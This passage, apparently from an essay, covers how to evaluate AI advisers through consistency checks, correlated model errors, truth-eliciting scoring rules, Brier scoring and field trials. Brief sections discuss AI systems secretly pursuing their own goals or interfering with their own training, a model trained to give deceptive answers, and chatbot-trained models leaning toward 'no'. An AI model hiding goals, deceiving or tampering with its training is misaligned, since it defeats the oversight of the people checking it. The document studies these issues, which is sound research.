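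The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. In 10.9 per cent of pairs, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. It seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, in 58.8 per cent of cases. In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

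GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but the chess result still shows that a system can be far better than any human and yet make occasional blunders that a novice can recognise. Such blunders may be hard to find by chance. A search that bred positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues also warn that passing every check doesn't prove that a system makes no errors, although a single violation proves that it has made one.

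### How bad a contradiction is

No forecaster is perfectly consistent, and a model that gives a probability of 48 per cent today and 50 per cent tomorrow may still be useful. Testers therefore need to measure how large a contradiction is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use the profit somebody could make from it.

They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b earns log b − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't. When the prices contradict each other, the trader can choose new ones that guarantee a profit. For an event with forecast f and its opposite with forecast g, the largest guaranteed profit is

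V = −2 log( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) )

This is zero when f and g add up to 1. For the adviser's 0.60 and 0.55 it is 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give roughly that profit. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the profit is 0.057. That seems right, because giving an event a 1 per cent chance in one answer and implying 11 per cent in another is a worse mistake than wavering between 40 and 50 per cent.

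Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasts from eight language models, some with more than one style of prompt. Since the events had already happened, they could also compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A lower score means more accurate forecasts. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

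| Check | What must hold | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well. If a forecaster says a treaty has a 0.6 chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 0.5 chance of being renewed by its members, the forecaster should give 0.3 for survival followed by renewal. Getting many such triples right is hard without some coherent picture of events. The negation check, which the officials used, was much less informative. On the news questions, forecasters that failed it more often tended to be slightly more accurate.

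The comparison involved only a few forecasters, and better models tend to be better at everything. A model's error rate on a standard exam of college-level knowledge correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The advantage of the checks is that testers can write them for events that haven't happened yet, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 on questions that will resolve in 2028.

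### The same moral question in different words

Testers can't correlate consistency with accuracy on moral questions, because they have no accuracy score. Contradictory moral advice is still a fault, whether or not there are moral truths, because nobody can follow it. Suppose a man is on an important call when his flatmate has a crisis. If he asks an adviser whether to leave the call and help, then whether to stay on the call instead of helping, and it answers "no" to both, he still doesn't know which to do.

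A language model's advice can change depending on whether the question is about doing something or about not doing it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, put moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. For one study they adapted everyday quarrels from Reddit and asked about each one both ways. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two versions, while the four models' answers shifted towards "no" by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

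Cheung and colleagues also found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so this preference isn't necessarily inconsistent. The bias towards "no" is harder to defend. It seems to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but a version without this training didn't. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how good they find a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. A user who gets a sensible answer to one question has no reason to ask the opposite question too.

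Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, repeated the exercise with 16 newer models and 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store", and separately with "He should not rob the store". American commercial models agreed with the first statement 40 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the second 98 per cent of the time, which would suggest that they almost always supported the robbery.

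The binary answers greatly overstate how often the models changed their moral position, although people reading the answers still found real instability. Two people read a sample of 198 answers across all the dilemmas and found that 38 per cent of the apparent endorsements were not endorsements. In most of these, the model's explanation opposed the action. Some models may have written "disagree" to mean that they disapproved of robbery. A model could also consistently reject both statements if it thought robbing the shop was permissible but not required, but only one answer in the sample took this view. In 13 per cent of the sampled answers, the verdict contradicted the reasons, which is a serious fault in an adviser whether or not its moral position changed.

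Several biases could produce the same flip. A model might avoid the word "yes", prefer whichever option comes last, or tend to affirm any statement it receives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases by varying the wording, order and labels independently in 1.35 million trials on ten recent models.

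With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". About 70 of those points came from the word itself and 21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna's gap on the same test was only 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna was 42 points more likely to endorse an action when that meant choosing the affirmative answer. On an ordinary reversed-question test, Sonnet would have ranked among the worst models and Luna among the best.

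Huang's other results are more encouraging. When the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings stayed fairly stable across 24 versions of the request. The models also explained their decisions in their own words, and another model recorded which side they had taken. These results mostly matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models seem to have reasonably steady positions that yes-or-no questions measure badly. A tester should therefore let the adviser answer at length, as it would for most people who ask for advice.

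### Which changes should alter the advice

A consistency check on advice depends on the tester correctly judging which changes to a question shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose a nurse asks whether to report a colleague who takes painkillers from the ward, and the adviser says yes. The answer should stay the same if she rewords the question, or if the colleague asks whether she should report him. It should probably change if he had the pharmacist's permission. If the missing tablets have left a patient in pain, the answer should still be yes, but the advice should be more urgent.

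Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, show how hard it can be to sort changes into these kinds. They took 2,939 accounts of quarrels from Reddit, had a model rewrite each in eleven ways, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was to blame. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time. That is about what chance would produce, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when shown the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, changed the verdict 24.3 per cent of the time.

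Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the moral content as unchanged by the retellings, and two people who checked 100 of the rewritten texts agreed that the basic conflict was the same in all 100. But people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out their worst behaviour, so a sensible reader might allow for this in a first-person account but not in a neutral summary. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable, but it seems unlikely that most are, since the same person with the same problem can get different advice depending on whether they write "I" or "she".

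Other rewrites add evidence. When the narrator admitted "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the models blamed the narrator more. This change was correct, because a pattern of behaviour is relevant to blame. A test that counted every changed verdict as a fault would wrongly penalise it.

The largest differences came from the form of the request. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions to a different place, asked for the explanation before the verdict, or let the models reply freely without instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three conditions in only 35.7 per cent of cases. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from four of the five possible verdicts. The sample therefore had a disproportionate number of quarrels in which nobody was clearly to blame, and verdicts were least stable in those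 cases. Still, findings about a model's moral views that rely on a single format partly reflect that format.

Testers also need separate scores for relevant and irrelevant edits, as with the adversarial and confirmatory tests that Haas and colleagues call for. An adviser that changes its answer after 3 of 40 irrelevant edits and 17 of 20 relevant ones is better than one that never changes its answer, but a test that counted only how often the answer stayed the same would rank the second adviser higher.

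### Consistent advisers that are wrong

A forecaster that gives every event a 50 per cent chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its forecasts carry no information. A confident adviser can be consistent and do even worse. Suppose it puts the chance that the AI agreement holds at 0.90 and the chance that it fails at 0.10, and then the agreement collapses. Its Brier score for the two forecasts is 0.81, where lower is better. The adviser that contradicted itself by giving the same two outcomes 0.60 and 0.55 scores 0.28.

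Removing a contradiction helps a little. The trader who exploits the adviser's 0.60 and 0.55 would move them to about 0.526 and 0.474. If the agreement collapses, this improves the Brier score from 0.281 to 0.277, and if it holds, from 0.231 to 0.225. The gain is small because most of the adviser's error comes from not knowing what the other states will do, which it can't learn by rearranging its own forecasts.

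Paleka and colleagues tried to repair inconsistent forecasts from GPT-4o-mini. They had it forecast several related questions, adjusted the answers until nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them, and used the adjusted answer as the new forecast. The repaired forecaster contradicted itself less on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had found a similarly mixed result when they changed only the instructions. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, serious negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

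*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides comparable evidence for moral advice. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared each pair in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments it judged better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

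| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Takes the narrator's side whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and half as sensitive to the order of the options, but it didn't judge any better. Its score fell on the fables, the only one of these tests with an answer key. It also became steadier only when giving verdicts. When it compared other people's arguments, swapping their order changed its preference more often than before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used one small model, trained each version only once, and rewarded good arguments rather than consistency. Still, anyone who tested the model only by reordering the options would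 have concluded that its moral judgment had improved considerably.

One could further object that consistency checks still depend on human judgment, because somebody has to decide which answers conflict. If developers train an adviser to pass their checks, they are training it to give answers that seem right to them when viewed together, which is just a more demanding kind of plausibility. Suppose a developer thinks that anyone who would let a doctor switch off a ventilator must also let the doctor decline to switch it on. An adviser that distinguishes the two cases will fail the developer's check, although many thoughtful people also distinguish them.

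The objection is weak against the rule that chances must add up to 1, but strong in ethics, where few such rules are beyond dispute. (Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, because it also involves checking whether judgments fit together.) One reply is that relying on plausibility does less harm if developers train the adviser in some other way and use the checks only to find mistakes. A failed check would then still be informative, whereas a pass after training on the checks mostly shows that the training worked.

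Repeating a test can show that its scores are stable, but not that they measure the quality of advice. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared the safety of language models in Norwegian without any labelled answers, and found that after ten reruns the scores settled to within about a point out of 100. They note that this doesn't show that the scores reflect safety in real use. In a more useful test, they compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly. Testers of advice could similarly damage an adviser, for example by hiding half of the relevant documents from it, and see whether its consistency score falls. If it doesn't, the score probably isn't measuring anything they care about.

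### Why a majority can be right when its members often aren't

Officials who don't trust one adviser might ask ten and follow the majority. The best argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each adviser has the same chance p of picking the correct one, independently of the others. If p is more than a half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single adviser, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of advisers grows.

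Condorcet's jury theorem gives the chance that a majority of advisers is right when each is right with probability p. If p is 0.6, three advisers produce a correct majority 65 per cent of the time, 11 do so 75 per cent of the time, and 101 do so 98 per cent of the time. Individual mistakes cancel out as long as the advisers make them on different occasions. If p is 0.4, adding advisers makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time. Nobody can measure p on a moral question, and if the question has no correct answer, the theorem doesn't apply.

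Independence is usually the assumption less likely to hold. Suppose that on half the questions the advisers form their views separately, and on the other half they all repeat a view from the same source, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Each adviser is still right 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 is now right about 79 per cent of the time (the average of 98 and 60) instead of 98, and even a million advisers could not raise that above 80.

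For numerical estimates, such as the chance that a treaty holds, there is a simple formula for how much a group is worth. Let each of n advisers make errors of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If σ² is the variance of one adviser's error, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent advisers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

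m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. If each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, their average is wrong by about 15, compared with 6 if they were independent. Adding more advisers hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. At a correlation of 0.1, ten advisers are worth about five independent ones.

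As with user ratings, averaging the advisers' answers doesn't remove a bias they all share. The correlation between their errors won't reveal that bias either, because it measures only how the errors vary around their means.

### Whether AI advisers make the same mistakes

AI advisers tend to make the same mistakes, partly because their developers train them on much the same text, often with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of one another's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of exam questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors,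 but so did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

The 60 per cent figure isn't a value of ρ, and it comes from exam questions rather than requests for advice. Researchers can't measure ρ directly without the right answers, because they need to know the advisers' errors. For moral advice they can only observe agreement, which may come from a shared bias, such as the lean towards "no" in all four models that Cheung and colleagues tested. If all four advise the man on the call against helping his flatmate, their agreement may reflect how he phrased the question more than the merits of helping. Agreement between models also varies with wording on a fixed set of dilemmas. Elkins and Chun found that pairs of models agreed 73 per cent of the time about statements that someone should do something, but only 59 per cent of the time about the same statements with "not"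 added.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this could be dangerous in their paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned with plans to have AI systems research whether the next AI system is safe. In their example, an AI system writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Somebody then has to combine the evidence into a single probability.

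Suppose the evidence in each of the ten papers is twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it isn't, and the reader starts at even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds double ten times to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on one assumption about how such systems work, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 33 per cent. A reader who treated the papers as independent would in that case underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct within its own scope.

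Bowkis and colleagues identify several sources of shared error. The AI researchers may be copies of one model or have learned from the same reward model, the people who review their work share biases, and certain methods and concepts are popular across the field. Some connections are easy to notice, such as two papers using the same technique, but others aren't. Three papers can be connected as a group even if every pair is independent, so checking pairs isn't enough. A single discovery, for instance that systems can interfere with their own training, could also undermine many papers at once.

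Bowkis and colleagues argue about what could go wrong, but they don't measure how strong the correlations are. They point out that human researchers share assumptions too, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an "aether", which doesn't exist. But it is reasonable to expect more overlap among a thousand copies of one model than among a thousand physicists, and the copies can produce ten papers in the time a physicist takes to write one.

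Someone who consults several AI advisers can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by choosing systems from different companies and giving them different documents to read. Disagreement between advisers also deserves more attention than agreement. If ten advisers that usually make the same mistakes all recommend a treaty, the tenth recommendation adds almost no evidence. If two of them object, something in the case has outweighed their tendency to agree, so their reasons are worth reading.

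### Rewarding answers without knowing the truth

Rewarding agreement also works poorly, because advisers can agree by all giving the most popular answer. Economists have designed payment schemes that also use other people's answers but reward honesty, even when nobody can check the truth. The simplest is called peer prediction.

Suppose two inspectors visit a restaurant kitchen separately. Half of all kitchens are dirty. An inspector notices the dirt in 80 per cent of dirty kitchens, and wrongly reports dirt in 10 per cent of clean ones. If the first inspector finds dirt, the chance that the second will find it is 72 per cent. If the first finds none, it is 23 per cent. The restaurant authority turns the first inspector's report into one of these two forecasts and pays the first inspector according to how well that forecast predicts the second inspector's report. A first inspector who has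 seen dirt expects to earn more by saying so, as long as the second inspector is honest.

This has two weaknesses. The authority must know all those percentages in advance, and the inspectors can also do well by agreeing to call every kitchen clean. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec published a method in *Science* that avoids the need for such percentages, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

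log( actual share / average predicted share )

where the average is a geometric one. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a positive score, even if most people gave a different answer.

For example, suppose 100 doctors read a hospital's consent form and say whether it misleads patients. Forty say it does, but on average the doctors predicted that only 25 per cent would. "Misleading" therefore scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60 say the form is fine, but the average prediction was 75 per cent, so "fine" scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority answer scores higher, perhaps because the doctors who spotted a misleading clause realised that many of their colleagues would miss it.

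This rule rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A doctor who finds the form misleading will expect more colleagues to agree with her than a doctor who finds it clear would expect. She will therefore expect the average prediction of that share to be too low, so her real opinion has the best expected score. Prelec adds a second score for accurate predictions. If the actual shares are 40 and 60 per cent and she predicted 30 and 70, this score is 0.4 × log(0.30/0.40) + 0.6 × log(0.70/0.60), or −0.02. A perfect prediction would score 0. His proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, and it shows only that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest.

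Researchers have begun to try these ideas on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored a model's answer by how much it helped a second model predict a third model's answer. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to give deceptive answers on these scores. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that calculated the scores was about sixty times smaller. The researchers could confirm this because their questions had known answers.

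These methods reward honest reports, which is a problem for moral or strategic advice because an adviser can honestly report a mistake. If every doctor had learned from the same textbook that such clauses are harmless, nearly all would call the form fine, predict that the others would too, and score about zero for a wrong answer. Ten copies of one AI model present much the same problem, because each can predict the others' answers almost perfectly even if it has no information about consent forms. The truth serum works best when some advisers have information that the rest don't, so an official who wants to use it should probably start by giving them different information.

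## Scoring advice after the event

An adviser can be honest, consistent and popular with users and still be wrong, but on many questions people eventually find out. A transport minister who hears in January that a rail strike will end by June can check in June. Retrospective scoring means waiting for the outcome and grading the forecast or advice against it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a method for scoring weather forecasts this way in 1950, and researchers have since applied it to forecasts by political experts. Advice is harder to score than a forecast, because it recommends one course of action over another and the minister sees the results of only the one taken.

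### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is still the usual score for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gave a strike a 90 per cent chance of ending by June and it ended in May, she scores 0.01. If it lasted into July, she scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

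The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.30, and if she says 50 per cent, it is 0.25. Her real opinion has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". A rule that only counted right and wrong calls would not be proper, because a forecaster would get the same credit for saying 51 per cent as for saying 99.

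Calibration, or how well a forecaster's probabilities match the actual frequency of events, isn't worth much alone. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says "30 per cent" every morning. Another says "60 per cent" on 40 mornings, and it rains on 24 of those days, and "10 per cent" on the other 60, when it rains on 6. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.15, and a standard formula explains the difference:

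Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the weather, so it is the same for both forecasters. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.06 for the second.

### How well people forecast politics

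The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting the forecasts he analysed in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he had collected more than 82,000 predictions by 2003 from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a figure of about 28,000, apparently because most questions had three possible answers and the higher figure counts the probability given to each answer separately.

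Tetlock found that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, whom he called foxes, did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs. Commentators often sum up Tetlock's book by saying that experts are terrible forecasters. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people were worse.

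Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to look up to 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the second group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

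On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Forecasts that a country was more likely than not to go nuclear were wrong 23 per cent of the time when specialists made them and 45 per cent of the time when others did. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some people can apparently forecast some subjects decades ahead, even when they spend only about a minute on each country. But the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

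The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show how much a score can depend on a single event. On average, the specialists gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 per cent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the others would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better).

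For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a war breaks out, forecasters who gave it a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3.

### The Canadian intelligence forecasts

Some government analysts have much better records than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. As Mandel explained in *Policy Options*, Barnes had run the Middle East and Africa division that wrote them. He had made his analysts attach a number to each phrase that expressed a probability, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent.

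The analysts' forecasts pointed to the actual outcome 94 per cent of the time and had an average Brier score of 0.074. They explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10, cut the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help a little less with new ones. An official with a scored record of an AI adviser's forecasts could correct the adviser's new forecasts in the same way.

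Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that the two sets of questions were too different to compare. In the Canadian study, 96 per cent of forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of Tetlock's had looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. A weather forecaster, for example, can get a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, than in St Louis. Mandel and Barnes (2017) later examined 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no evidence that the analysts' skill came mainly from easy topics. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to measure how hard a question was before its answer was known.

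Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

Vague wording also prevents scoring. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Exact figures can also be hard to score if they come without a margin of error. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in the world in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so a judge could call the forecast either right or wrong. Asking an AI adviser for probabilities, ranges and deadlines at the start makes its advice easier to score later.

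### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. But a newer contest with live human competitors had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

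### From forecasts to advice

Forecasters in these contests mostly predict what will happen, but someone who wants advice needs to know what would happen under each option. The obvious approach is to get a forecast for each option and score the one for the option that is taken. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains how people have tried this with prediction markets, in which traders bet on events. To find out whether a mask mandate would save lives in a pandemic, people can set up one market on the number of deaths with a mandate and another on the number without one.

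These forecasts can be accurate and still lead to bad advice. Suppose a bad pandemic and a mild one are equally likely. A mandate would cut deaths by a tenth in either case, from 100,000 to 90,000 in the bad one and from 20,000 to 18,000 in the mild one. But governments impose mandates in 90 per cent of bad pandemics and only 10 per cent of mild ones. The correct forecast is then 82,800 deaths if there is a mandate and 28,000 if there isn't. An adviser that only compared these two numbers would advise against a mandate, even though it would save lives.

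AI systems have had trouble even with ordinary conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since, but were still behind top superforecasters.

The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study the harder question of cause and effect. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point as often as they like. They can see both paths and score an AI system's forecast of the difference. Nobody knows how well skill at *Freeciv* carries over to real governments, though Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in both.

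Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) that year, and AI did solve one. One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

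### How many decisions it takes to tell two advisers apart

Even if somebody could mark every recommendation right or wrong, luck would hide large differences between advisers. If one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each advises on 20 decisions, the worse one will have more right answers about one time in five. People also tend to forget about luck when they know how a decision turned out.

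With n decisions each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n)

which is about 0.67/√n. Testers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of "detecting" one between advisers that are equally good. To get both, the true difference of 0.10 has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

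n = 2.8² × 0.45 / 0.10²

or about 350 decisions from each adviser. A government that made ten comparable decisions a year would need 35 years of records, and developers replace their models every few months. Large differences are much easier to find. If the better adviser were right 80 per cent of the time, about 80 decisions each would be enough.

Testers need fewer questions to compare two advisers if both answer the same ones, because both will tend to get the hard ones wrong. If exactly one of the two advisers is right on 20 per cent of the questions, about 155 shared questions are enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Forecasting benchmarks make this easy, because two AI systems can answer the same thousand questions in an afternoon. But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and a hundred forecasts about the same war provide much less evidence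 than a hundred forecasts about unrelated events.

### Trials that give some people AI advice

When many people face similar decisions, a randomised trial can estimate the average effect of an AI system's advice by comparing people who received it with people who didn't. The trial can't show what would have happened to a particular shopkeeper without the advice.

The best-known early example is a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, which Otis and colleagues first published in 2023. Some owners could ask a GPT-4 business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that were already doing well gained 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while those doing badly lost 8 to 10 per cent. In the first version, the researchers suggested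 that the weaker businesses had asked for help with harder problems.

User ratings would probably have missed this pattern, because an owner who loses 8 per cent can't tell that the advice was responsible. The trial also had limits, since it could reliably have detected only average effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more if the researchers had split the owners evenly and not used the owners' earlier results. The researchers also didn't measure how the advice affected the owners' competitors. If a baker cuts her prices on the mentor's advice and takes customers from the baker next door, her profits rise, but the neighbourhood may be no better off.

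In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. They compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Doctors who later reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better.

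The reviewers may still have been right. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so better care makes little difference to the average outcome. If 4 per cent of patients normally fail to recover and a tool reduces this to 3.5 per cent, a trial needs about 23,000 patients in each group to detect the improvement reliably. Expert grades can show an improvement with far fewer patients, but the result depends on the experts being right.

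A trial can also show that good advice doesn't help the people who get it. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, AI models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in barely a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some of the models' users left out important symptoms, and others didn't take up a correct suggestion. These models are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

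In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested personal advice, by having 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. This is discouraging, though three weeks is a short time to judge advice about changing careers. Wellbeing is also a questionable measure of moral advice, because someone who rightly takes in a sick parent may well be less happy as a result.

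### Tests on past decisions

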